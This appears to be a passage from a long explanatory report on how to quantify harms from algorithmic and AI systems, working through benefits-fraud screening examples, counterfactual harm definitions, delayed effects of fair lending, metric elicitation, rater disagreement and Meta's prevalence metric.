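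These interviews show what kinds of difficulty practitioners meet, but not how common they are. The researchers sent unsolicited emails to 73 people and got one interview, and those who agreed to talk were probably more frustrated than average. Still, their complaints fit the results on prediction. If bias in one task doesn't predict bias in another, a company needs a test for its own product. But a private test would also suit a firm that wanted a flattering score, because nobody outside can examine the items.

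One participant's organisation wanted a small set of cases that a system must pass before release, "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything". This could ease the conflict, since a list that short can be specific to the product, and an outsider can read all of it and argue about what is missing. It would also reveal a bias found in the interviews, where some practitioners gave low priority to measuring harms that they had no clear way to fix. For the people affected, a serious harm that nobody can fix is a reason not to release the system, though an engineer with limited time may find it sensible to give measuring it low priority.

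## Stating the harm so that it can be counted

Worries about an AI system usually start out vague, for example "the fraud software is unfair to claimants". Before anyone can count the harm, somebody has to answer six questions, preferably before seeing any results:

1. Whom does the system harm?
2. What happens to them?
3. Over what period?
4. How severe is it?
5. What is the baseline, the situation with which to compare the system's effects?
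6. How many people were exposed to the system?

The answers should fit into a sentence whose parts can each be checked, such as "Of the 100,000 entitled claimants we screened last year, 600 lost their payments for six weeks, and none of them would have lost anything without the software."

The harm must also be clearly linked to the system's behaviour, though the system need not be the only cause (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023, *Adding Structure to AI Harm*). There is such a link when a hiring tool recommends candidates by name and this leads to discrimination, but not when a child accidentally calls an expensive number on a phone that has an AI assistant. Hoffmann and Frase also distinguish tangible harms, such as injuries and lost money, from intangible ones, such as lost privacy. Communities agree less on intangible harms, so it is easier to start with tangible ones.

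Some ratings look like measurements of harm but leave all six questions unanswered. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, has published tables for rating possible harms from 1 to 5. For discrimination in jobs, housing and education, a system gets a 5 if nobody has dealt with bias at any stage, or if the system is known for bias, and a 1 if its developers have dealt with it adequately. The tables are meant to help regulators decide which uses of AI deserve attention, and they may do that well. But a firm could earn a low rating mostly by documenting its precautions, so the rating is poor evidence of what happened to applicants.

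### A worked example: benefits screening

Suppose a benefits office uses software to look for fraud among 100,000 claimants, all of whom are in fact entitled to their money. The software wrongly flags 600 of them, and each loses €250 a week for six weeks:

600 × €250 × 6 = €900,000

The office could instead report only that the false-positive rate, the share of entitled claimants wrongly flagged, is one percentage point higher for group B than for group A. Here is one way both statements could be true:

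| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entitled claimants screened | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 320 | 280 | 600 |
| False-positive rate | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Money lost | €480,000 | €420,000 | €900,000 |
| Loss per claimant screened | €6 | €21 | €9 |

Rates of 10% and 11% would also produce a one-point gap, but the software would then wrongly flag 10,200 people, who would lose €15.3 million in total. The office could close the gap by wrongly flagging 1.4% of group A as well. Its score on the published metric would then be perfect, but the number of victims would rise to 1,400 and their total loss to €2.1 million.

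The breakdown by group should include how long the harm lasts, which a comparison of error rates does not measure. Six weeks might be an average of different waits. If group A waits 4.25 weeks for its payments to resume and group B waits eight, the total is still €900,000, but group B now bears €560,000 of it.

The office should also say whether it eventually repays the money. If it does, the lasting financial loss may be zero, but 600 households still went six weeks without the payment (3,600 household-weeks in all), and some will have missed their rent.

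Finally, the office needs a sound way to find the wrong flags. If it counts only successful appeals, and 200 of the 600 victims appeal successfully, it will report a loss of €300,000. Making appeals harder would reduce the figure further. Rechecking a random sample of all flagged cases avoids this problem.

### Deciding what counts as severe

Money is only a rough guide to severity, since €250 a week may be a small part of one household's income and all of another's. Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, a report from California Polytechnic State University, suggest starting from what people need to be able to do and be to live well. They take this "capabilities approach" from Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen. An organisation selects the capabilities that matter in its field, such as bodily health, chooses a metric for each, and enters the results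 on a "Human Impact Scorecard", which can include descriptions as well as numbers. The benefits office might measure bodily health by counting the households that went without food or medicine while their payments were stopped.

One of their examples is a hospital choosing between two AI tools that diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. One tool has more false positives, which lead to needless treatment, and the other has more false negatives, which delay treatment until it is less likely to work. Suppose that among 10,000 patients, the first tool misses 10 cases and raises 300 false alarms, while the second misses 40 and raises 100. The second makes less than half as many errors, but it leaves 30 more people untreated. The hospital can't choose sensibly until someone states what each kind of error does to a patient.

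Jenkins and Nericcio acknowledge that this works best for narrow questions. "Machine learning in medicine" is too broad, and even "skin cancer" may need narrowing to a type with a well-understood prognosis. Their case studies illustrate the scorecard but do not show that organisations using it do less harm. An organisation that fills in its own scorecard could also leave out the capabilities it damages.

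A checklist makes such omissions easier to spot. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and grouped the harms into five types. The last column applies each type to the benefits office.

| Type of harm | What it covers | What the benefits office could count |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping, demeaning or erasing social groups | Letters wrongly describing claimants as suspected fraudsters, by group |
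| Allocative | Lost opportunities and economic losses | Weeks of payment lost |
| Quality-of-service | Extra work, alienation or lost benefits when a system works worse for some groups | Extra hours spent resubmitting documents that the software misread |
| Interpersonal | Loss of control, violence, worse health, violations of privacy | Claimants who needed medical help after losing payments |
| Societal | Damage to information, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Entitled people who stopped claiming because they feared an accusation |

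About 80% of the articles described more than one type of harm, so an evaluator who has found a financial loss should look for other types too. Quality-of-service harm is particularly easy to overlook because the system still partly works. Shelby and colleagues cite research in which speech recognition got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The extra time people spend repeating and correcting themselves is a harm that evaluators could measure in minutes.

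The checklist has gaps. The review focused on academic publications with mostly Eurocentric views and left out advocacy by affected communities. Shelby and colleagues warn that any taxonomy can divert attention from harms it doesn't list. An evaluator should therefore leave an empty row in the table and ask claimants what belongs there.

### How the choice of outcome can decide the result

A careful count can still miss the harm if it uses the wrong outcome. In the best-known example, an American algorithm selected patients for extra help by the cost of their care and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. An evaluator who checked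 only whether the algorithm predicted costs correctly could have approved it. Counting "seriously ill patients who were refused extra help" would have required data on illness, which would have shown the disparity. Even that count would not measure the final harm, which depends on how much the extra help would have improved the patients' health.

In lending, the outcome that matters may come months after the decision. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, examined how loans change a group's average credit score:

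Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with credit score *x*, τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the average change in a borrower's score. That change depends on the probability of repayment, ρ(x):

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, is the loss from defaulting.

Suppose repaying adds 75 points and defaulting costs 150. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it will want a chance above 80%. Now take a group of 100 applicants, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. The expected changes in their scores are +52.5, +7.5 and −60. If the bank lends to the safest applicants first, the results are:

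| Loans to the group | Change in the group's average score | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 | 2 |
| 50 | +12.75 | 11 |
| 60 | +6.75 | 17 |
| 80 | −5.25 | 29 |

Without a rule on approval rates, the bank makes 20 loans. If it must match another group's approval rate of 50%, this group's average score rises by more than it would without the rule. At 60%, the average still rises, but by less than without the rule, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 80%, the average falls, which they call active harm. The demographic parity gap is zero at all three rates.

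Liu and colleagues proved that equal approval rates and equal true-positive rates can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. Their lending simulations, based on American credit scores from 2003, agreed with the theory but did not follow real borrowers. The basic model also assumes that refusals don't change applicants' scores on average, which may understate the harm refusals do. If a bank underestimates how reliably a group repays, a rule that makes it lend more to that group is less likely to do damage. The results therefore show that a lender should track what happens to its borrowers, but not that fairness criteria are generally harmful. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes how to train a model to be as accurate as possible while keeping a chosen measure of later impact within set limits.

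### Compared with what?

With 50 loans, the group's average score rises, but 11 borrowers default instead of two. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a "harm rate" as the share of individuals who do worse under one action than they would have under another. This rate can be large even when the average improves. But calculating it requires knowing what would have happened to each person under the other action, and researchers disagree about how to make that comparison.

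Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, begin with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while the second cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 20 of every 100 patients die. With the first treatment, all 20 would have died anyway. With the second, 10 of the 20 would have lived if doctors had left them alone. Death rates can't distinguish the treatments, though doctors would favour the first. Richens and colleagues therefore compare each person's well-being *U* with what it would have been under a default action, such as giving no treatment, and count only the losses:

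harm = average of max(0, U under the default − U under the action)

By this measure, the first treatment has a harm of 0 and the second has a harm of 0.1.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that under this formula anyone who takes the default action can never do harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives a harm of zero. Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default level of well-being. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is below that level and worse than an alternative outcome. The level depends on context. Withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, who can expect one, but not in a country where tips are unusual.

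Their example of an autonomous car shows how much these choices matter. The car detects a stationary vehicle that it would hit in eight seconds, but the driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. Hitting the vehicle would have injured him much more severely. We can give the severe crash a value of 0, hitting the fence 0.5 and escaping unhurt 1.

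If the default action is to carry on, Richens and colleagues' basic formula gives max(0, 0 − 0.5) = 0, so the car did no harm. If the default level is that of an uninjured Bob, the car harmed him by Beckers and colleagues' definition. It did not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. But this argument leaves out the option of alerting Bob, who says he could then have swerved to safety. If he is right, there was a better alternative and the harm was strict.

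Beckers and colleagues do not claim to settle this dispute, but they see it as an advantage that their definition makes the disagreement explicit. Richens and colleagues reply that this definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions and is too hard to compute except for simple models. The practical lesson for someone measuring harm is to publish the baseline and the alternatives considered, so that people like Bob can propose others.

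A later objection concerns what happens when there are more than two options. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invent three approaches to tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Approach | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the other half |
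| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. A hospital could therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, each time helping at least as many patients as it harmed, and leave most patients worse off than if it had done nothing. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average well-being, which can't produce such a cycle. But the average rank here is 3.5 for all three options, so comparing averages doesn't distinguish the treatment that never kills from the one that does.

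The circle depends on changing the baseline at each step. If the hospital compares both drugs with no treatment, strong antibiotics harm at most half of patients and weak ones harm at least two-thirds, so the strong ones are clearly less harmful. A firm that compares each new version of its software only with the previous one could go round the same circle, reporting an improvement every time. It should also compare every version with at least one fixed baseline.

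Sawant and Stensrud also point out that a trial cannot reveal how many individuals a treatment harmed, only upper and lower limits, because each patient receives only one treatment. A benefits office can do better because it can have caseworkers and software assess the same files. Suppose caseworkers wrongly flag 700 people and the software wrongly flags 600. From the totals alone, the software could have harmed anywhere from 0 to 600 people whom caseworkers would have left alone. If 450 people are on both lists, the software spared 250 people and harmed 150 new ones.

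When nobody can observe an outcome, researchers can state what their conclusion assumes about it. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, estimated how much harm children would suffer if an algorithm alone chose which cases to take up. Where the algorithm agreed with the staff, the researchers used the outcomes they had observed. Where staff had taken up a case that the algorithm would have dismissed, the researchers assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that the child would have fared no worse if the case had been dismissed. For cases that only the algorithm would have taken up, they tried a range of values for how much intervention helps. A reader can then see how favourable the assumptions must be before the algorithm looks better than the staff.

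### What incident databases can supply

Incident databases collect reports of harm that has already happened. The largest source for the work described here is the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports from experts and members of the public. Hoffmann and Frase applied their framework to around 70 of its incidents. They separate harms that occurred from near misses, which can warn developers before anyone gets hurt.

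MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate reported AI incidents in 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. According to MIT, the model agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But the tracker can't correct for which incidents people choose to report, and the reports vary in quality, so MIT advises treating trends as indicative. Because the tracker rates incidents one by one, it also misses harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs.

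For measuring harm, the main limitation is that the databases don't record how many people were exposed. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = people exposed × rate of harm × share of harms reported

Suppose a product has one million users and harms one in 10,000 of them, and a tenth of those 100 victims report it. That makes 10 reports. A year later, it has four million users and harms one in 20,000, and a fifth of those 200 victims report it, which makes 40 reports. The reports have quadrupled, while the number of victims has doubled and each user's risk has halved. Someone with only the reports couldn't tell whether the number of victims or the risk to each user had risen or fallen. Databases of such reports are better for finding kinds of harm to investigate, and for disproving a claim that a certain harm never occurs.

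### Counting distress among ChatGPT users

Chatbot companies, by contrast, know how many people use their products but rarely know what happens to them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. The newsletter Platformer multiplied those rates by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

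| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The denominator is the number of people active in a given week. Adding the rows would count some people twice because the categories overlap, and multiplying by 52 would count the same people repeatedly.

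Rare conditions are also hard to count accurately, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 500 of one million users show a certain sign. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else will find 450 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Counting the flags would give a rate of 0.145%, almost three times the true rate of 0.05%. OpenAI's post does not give its detection system's error rates, so outsiders can't correct its figures for these errors.

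More than 170 clinicians helped with the work, but the post does not describe them checking the prevalence estimates. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 of the models' responses and agreed on whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and how much depends on how often clinicians approve responses. If each clinician approved half the responses at random, they would agree 50% of the time, so 74%, the middle of the reported range, would be about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each approved 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and 74% would be only slightly better than chance.

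OpenAI also reported that the updated model gave 65–80% fewer undesirable responses in recent use, by the company's own criteria. Clinicians who compared responses to difficult conversations found a smaller reduction, 39–52%. The two ranges have different baselines, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 for the first and the older GPT-4o for the second.

All these figures measure signs of distress or the quality of responses, not how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many users would have been distressed without it, and some may have found it helpful. To count the harm, researchers would have to find out what happened to people after their conversations and compare them with similar people who did not use ChatGPT or who used a different version.

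OpenAI's 2026 updates do not fill this gap. In February, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly use at over 900 million and reported that a California court had coordinated several mental-health cases involving ChatGPT. In May, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported 50% better performance on long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. Neither post gave new prevalence rates. In September, *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a new test of ChatGPT's responses, which was developed with over 80 experts. ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users by then. At the 2025 rate, 1.5 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, but no published evidence shows that the rate has stayed the same.

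Independent testing has improved too. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce reported on over 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 AI model variants. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes responded poorly when suicide came up in creative writing or roleplay. Because the users were simulated, the test could identify dangerous responses but could not count the people harmed by them.

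## Learning from people which errors and outcomes matter

Even a careful count of harms can leave a hard choice, because a change to a system may reduce one harm and increase another. Suppose the benefits office could switch to a more cautious version of its fraud software. The new version would stop payments to 200 entitled claimants instead of 600, but it would miss 900 frauds instead of 300. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a wrongly stopped payment is compared with a missed fraud. If the office alone decides how much weight to give each error, it can choose weights that favour the software it already has. Claimants could set the weights instead, but few people can give such numbers when asked.

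### How metric elicitation works

Metric elicitation infers the weight from people's choices between pairs of outcomes. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, introduced the method for systems that make yes-or-no predictions. In its simplest form, it assumes that a person judges such a system by a weighted sum:

score = a × TN + (1 − a) × TP

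Here TP (true positives) is the share of all cases that the system correctly flags, TN (true negatives) is the share that it correctly leaves alone, and *a* is a weight between 0 and 1. For a claimant whose *a* is 0.8, wrongly stopping a payment is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as bad as missing a fraud.

The weight also determines whom the office should flag. If a claimant has a probability *p* of committing fraud, flagging them adds (1 − a)p to the expected score, and not flagging them adds a(1 − p). Flagging is at least as good when (1 − a)p ≥ a(1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ a. Someone with a weight of 0.8 therefore wants the office to flag only people who are at least 80% likely to be committing fraud.

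Each choice between two versions of the software narrows the range in which the weight can lie. The cautious version spares 400 entitled claimants and misses 600 more frauds, so a person should prefer it only if 400a is greater than 600(1 − a), which means that *a* is above 0.6. A researcher can pick pairs of versions whose dividing line falls in the middle of the remaining range, so that each answer halves it. The search for a weight of 0.8 would go like this:

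| Question | Dividing line | Version the person prefers | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | More cautious | 0.500–1.000 |
| 2 | 0.750 | More cautious | 0.750–1.000 |
| 3 | 0.875 | Less cautious | 0.750–0.875 |
| 4 | 0.813 | Less cautious | 0.750–0.813 |
| 5 | 0.781 | More cautious | 0.781–0.813 |
| 6 | 0.797 | More cautious | 0.797–0.813 |
| 7 | 0.805 | Less cautious | 0.797–0.805 |

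Seven consistent answers thus fix the weight to within 0.01. The published procedure is slower. In each round it takes five versions with evenly spaced thresholds and asks people to compare each with its neighbour, so each halving takes four questions and the same precision takes 28 answers. This procedure also works for metrics that are not weighted sums, such as the F1 score, and it can expose contradictions. For example, no weighted sum fits the answers of someone who prefers a threshold of 0.25 to one of 0.5 but also prefers 0.75 to 0.5.

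### Noisy answers and the wrong formula

Hiranandani and colleagues assume that people answer correctly unless the two versions have nearly the same score, differing by less than some amount *e*. They proved that the error in the recovered weights is then at most

√2 × ε + (2 / k₀) × √(2k₁e)

where ε is the width at which the search stops, and k₀ and k₁ describe how many cases lie close to the person's preferred threshold. Asking more questions reduces only the first term. If k₀ and k₁ are both 1 and people can't distinguish scores that differ by less than 0.001, the second term is about 0.09, nine times the precision that the seven answers seemed to give.

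People also get easy comparisons wrong, which this model of noise leaves out. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten users with experience of reinforcement learning, a way of training software by reward, made the wrong choice in 12.8% of pairwise comparisons. That was a different kind of task, but if claimants made independent errors at the same rate, the chance of seven correct answers in a row would be 0.872⁷, or 38%. The search never returns to a range it has discarded, so a claimant with a weight of 0.8 who answers the first question wrongly will get an estimate of 0.5 or less.

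Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise the chance of a correct result to about 72% and would require 21 questions. But according to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), repeated answers from one user can be hard to get. Another user's answers may not be a substitute, because people's preferences differ.

The formula itself may not fit what a person values. A claimant might believe that the office must never wrongly stop more than 100 payments, however much fraud it misses. No fixed weight can express that view, but the procedure will produce a weight anyway. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) allows for more complicated preferences by adding squared terms, but a more flexible formula has more unknowns to find. In one of Hiranandani and colleagues' tests, which used a ratio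 of two weighted sums, the procedure recovered a simulated person's weights of 0.60 and 0.40 as 0.16 and 0.84. The recovered formula would have badly misrepresented what the person valued, although it would have been good enough for choosing between classifiers because it gave them scores nearly proportional to the true ones.

*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test with people. Ten participants, aged 25 to 28, saw charts showing how many of 100 patients each of two cancer-diagnosis models got right and wrong, and chose the model they preferred. Once the search had settled on a weight, they made 15 more choices between random pairs. The elicited formula predicted 73% of these choices for one participant and at least 87% for each of the others.

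None of the ten participants could say with full confidence how much worse a missed cancer was than a false alarm, which supports asking indirectly. But the study had no baseline. All ten thought a missed cancer was worse, so the simple rule "choose the model that misses fewer cancers" might have predicted their choices just as well.

The participants also disagreed widely. By their elicited weights, a missed cancer was as bad as 1.8 false alarms for one participant and 31 for two others. A model using the first weighting would clear a patient with a 10% chance of cancer, while a model using the second would flag the same patient.

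### Adding fairness to the formula

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extended the method to differences between groups. They assume that people want to minimise a cost:

cost = (1 − λ) × (weighted error rates) + λ × (weighted gaps in error rates between groups)

The procedure finds the weights on the errors, the weights on the gaps, and λ, which sets how much equality matters compared with accuracy. People first compare pairs of systems that treat all groups alike, so only the errors can affect their choices. The procedure then gives one group an extreme treatment, such as flagging everyone, and varies the other group's error rates to find the weights on the gaps. Finally, it searches for λ.

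For yes-or-no decisions about two groups, this takes about 550 comparisons at the precision the paper used, and more than 250 at a much coarser precision. Three groups would need over 1,200. The paper's tests used simulated respondents, who don't get tired, so they show that the mathematics works but give no evidence that claimants could complete the task or would answer consistently.

The formula can also reward levelling down. The benefits office could close its one-point gap by wrongly flagging more people in the group with the lower rate, which would raise its overall rate of wrong flags from 0.6% to 1.4%. If only wrong flags matter, the formula's total would go from (1 − λ) × 0.6 + λ × 1.0 to (1 − λ) × 1.4, which is lower, and so counts as better, whenever λ is above 0.44. The office could then cite the answers of a claimant who cares a lot about equality to justify wrongly flagging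 800 more people. Before using anyone's weights, the office should show that person what decision the weights lead to, in numbers of people, and ask whether they agree.

### Which fairness metrics people choose

A more direct approach is to explain several metrics to people and let them choose. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) did this with members of the public in *I think this is fair*, using a model that rated loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. In sessions of nearly two hours, participants decided which of 20 applicant features mattered for fairness, chose a metric for each, and said how much unfairness they would accept.

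The 26 participants in the analysis produced 128 pairs of a feature and a metric. Nobody chose demographic parity, one of the metrics experts use most. The most popular choice, with 31 pairs, was counterfactual fairness, which requires a decision to stay the same if only one feature of the applicant changes. In 28 cases, people made up their own metric, usually by combining existing ones. Twenty participants used different metrics for different features, and many worried about features that discrimination law ignores, such as whether the applicant had a telephone. For the most common pairs, participants accepted average deviations of about 3% to 6%, which is stricter than the 10% or 20% that experts often allow.

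*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up study in which 18 people wrote their own criteria and a researcher helped turn them into formulas. Of the 47 criteria, 18 concerned how the model used information, and ten of those required it to ignore certain features. Demographic parity had some support this time, as two participants combined it with counterfactual fairness.

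A lender could satisfy some of these choices too easily. If it deletes gender from the model's inputs, changing an applicant's gender can't change the decision, so the model gets a perfect score for counterfactual fairness. But the model may still treat women worse because of other inputs that differ between women and men, such as occupation. Three participants in the follow-up study proposed a metric that wasn't on the researchers' list, the share of creditworthy applicants that the model rejects. This metric is harder to satisfy without helping anyone, because it counts people who suffer a particular harm and a lender can't improve it by treating another group worse.

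Both studies were small and used the same dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, and no participant's own loan depended on the result. The first study recruited 30 people but left four out of its analysis because they thought fairness meant judging applicants by whether they could afford the loan, which did not fit the study's focus on outcomes. Leaving them out was reasonable for the researchers' question, but a firm that set its metrics this way would have excluded more than a tenth of the people it consulted.

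### Feedback that made a loan model less fair

Another option is to let people judge individual decisions and retrain the model on their answers. Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, tried this in two online studies. In the first, 58 people spent 20 minutes reviewing a model's decisions on loan applications. They marked decisions as fair or unfair and could change how much weight the model gave to features such as income or car ownership. They did not see what their feedback did to the model. In the second study, 66 people gave similar feedback on a model with different training data and saw updated fairness metrics after each response.

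When someone marked a decision as unfair, the researchers reversed the outcome recorded for that application and added the relabeled application to the training data. The table shows the impact ratio before and after they retrained the model on everyone's feedback. A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates.

| Study and feature | Before | "Unfair" labels only | Labels and weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
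| First study: gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| First study: marital status | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| First study: age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Second study: gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Second study: marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Second study: age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

In the first study, feedback improved all three ratios slightly, although using labels alone lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 65.0%. In the second, the labels improved the results for marital status but worsened those for gender and age. Adding the weight changes made all three ratios worse than at the start, and the ratio for gender fell below the usual 0.8 threshold. Error rates also became less equal, with the average gap in true-positive and false-positive rates rising from 0.34 to 0.42 between age groups and from 0.14 to 0.20 between men and women.

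Some of this may reflect hurried work. Seventeen participants in the second study complained of too much information or too little time, and 35 said they had relied at least partly on intuition. Everyone also saw the applications in the same order, so many people reviewed the same ones and the training data could contain contradictory labels. The retraining method may also have misrepresented people's views. A person who objects to the use of marital status is objecting to the reason for a decision, but the label used for retraining records only that the outcome was wrong.

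Whether the feedback was bad depends on the fairness metric. When asked beforehand what fairness meant to them, 31 of the 66 participants chose treating people the same whether or not the law protects them, which is close to counterfactual fairness. The retrained model did about as well as the original on counterfactual fairness. Taka and colleagues acknowledge that identifying "bad" feedback requires choosing a fairness metric first. A firm that makes that choice can discard feedback from people who disagree with its choice and still say that it consulted the public. Neither study could show whether borrowers would have been better off, because no lender used the retrained models.

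### When raters disagree

Combining everyone's feedback can also hide a disagreement between groups. Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's answer. In a group of 80 raters, 10% call it unsafe, and in a group of 20, 60% do:

(80 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.60) / 100 = (8 + 12) / 100 = 20%

A developer who goes by the majority will record the answer as safe, even though most of the second group disagree. The pooled figure also depends on whom the developer recruits. It would be 35% with equal numbers from each group, and 12.5% with 95 raters from the first group and five from the second. A firm could therefore improve its safety score by changing the mix of raters without changing the chatbot's answer.

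Reporting the groups separately solves this problem but requires enough raters in each. When 12 of the 20 raters in the second group call the answer unsafe, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The two groups almost certainly differ, but the second group's majority could be due to chance. Reducing the margin of error to ten percentage points would require more than 90 raters from that group.

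Most datasets can't support such a comparison, because they have only a few ratings per item or keep only the majority verdict. The DICES dataset, which Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, keeps each individual rating of the safety of chatbot conversations, along with details about the rater such as age, gender and ethnicity. One part contains 350 conversations, each rated by more than 100 people. Researchers can use it to check whether a particular group considers a conversation harmful when most raters consider it safe.

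Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains a model on individual ratings to predict how each rater would judge a new item. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, for example six people from each group, and the system predicts the jurors' votes and combines them into a verdict. In a test, content moderators chose their own juries, and the verdicts differed from a standard classifier's in 14% of cases.

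A balanced jury does not guarantee that a minority's view will count. In the chatbot example, a jury of 12 with six members from each group would cast an average of 4.2 votes for "unsafe", and the answer would usually pass. Even if the answer could hurt the second group, its members would need about ten of the 12 seats to win most votes. Blocking any answer that most members of an affected group consider unsafe would be simpler and easier for outsiders to check. If votes are predicted, a firm could also claim to have consulted a group when it had only used a model to predict its members' votes.

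### Participation-washing

Sloane and colleagues argue in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that involving people in the design of AI can become a kind of ethics-washing, which they call participation-washing. They distinguish participation as work, such as labelling data, from participation as consultation and participation as justice, which involves lasting relationships and shared power. A firm participation-washes when it presents work or consultation as justice. All the methods above are open to this charge, because a firm can use any of them and ignore the results.

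The best defence is to give people power over the choice of metric. Before anyone sees results, the benefits office could agree with claimants' organisations to adopt the version of the software most claimants prefer, or explain publicly why it has not. These organisations should also approve how the office explains the options, because whoever writes the explanations can influence the choice. Truong and colleagues cite research in which members of the public interpreted the same metric differently depending on the explanation they received.

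People must also know that they are expressing a preference. The 2020 paper on fair metric elicitation suggests that a company could try out two classifiers on its users and treat their level of engagement as a preference. But users may spend more time with a system for many reasons, even if they don't accept its errors. A firm that used engagement this way could claim public support from people who didn't know their behavior was being counted as a preference.

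Participants should receive proper pay for the two hours they spend judging pairs of systems. Participants in the 2025 study of metric choice received a £15 voucher for sessions averaging 110 minutes, or about £8 an hour, which is less than the British minimum wage for adults. Paying 200 claimants £15 an hour for two hours would cost £6,000, a small sum for an office that screens 100,000 people. The pay must not depend on the answers, and somebody other than the office should choose the participants, because the office could otherwise invite only people likely to agree with it.

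The office should publish each person's elicited weight and group, without names, as well as the averages, so that readers can see how people disagree. Readers could then count the people in each group who prefer the cautious software, which are those with a weight above 0.6. Suppose 70 of 100 claimants and 30 of 100 other taxpayers prefer it. The office could truthfully report that the public is evenly split, but the separate figures would show that most of the people whose payments are at risk want the change. The office should also keep publishing the numbers of wrongly stopped payments and missed frauds separately, so that readers who reject these weights can apply their own.

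## Surveying users about harm: Instagram's two sets of numbers

A social media company has no record of whether a message frightened the person who received it, so the most direct way to count such harms is to ask users. The best-documented case is Instagram, where AI systems recommend much of what people see. In 2021 its owner, now called Meta, measured harm on the app in two ways. It published an estimate of how often users viewed content that broke its rules. It also ran an internal survey in which just over half of users reported a bad experience in the previous week, but the public learned of those results only through a whistleblower and a lawsuit.

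### The metric Meta published

Meta calls its published measure prevalence:

prevalence = views of content that breaks the rules / views of all content

Meta estimates prevalence from a sample of views. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that reviewers label the content in each sampled view, and that for some violations Meta samples more heavily where it expects to find them. Measuring rare violations requires very large samples. At a prevalence of 0.05%, 10,000 randomly chosen views contain only about five violations, too few to tell 0.05% from 0.03%. For the rarest kinds of violation, Meta gives only an upper limit.

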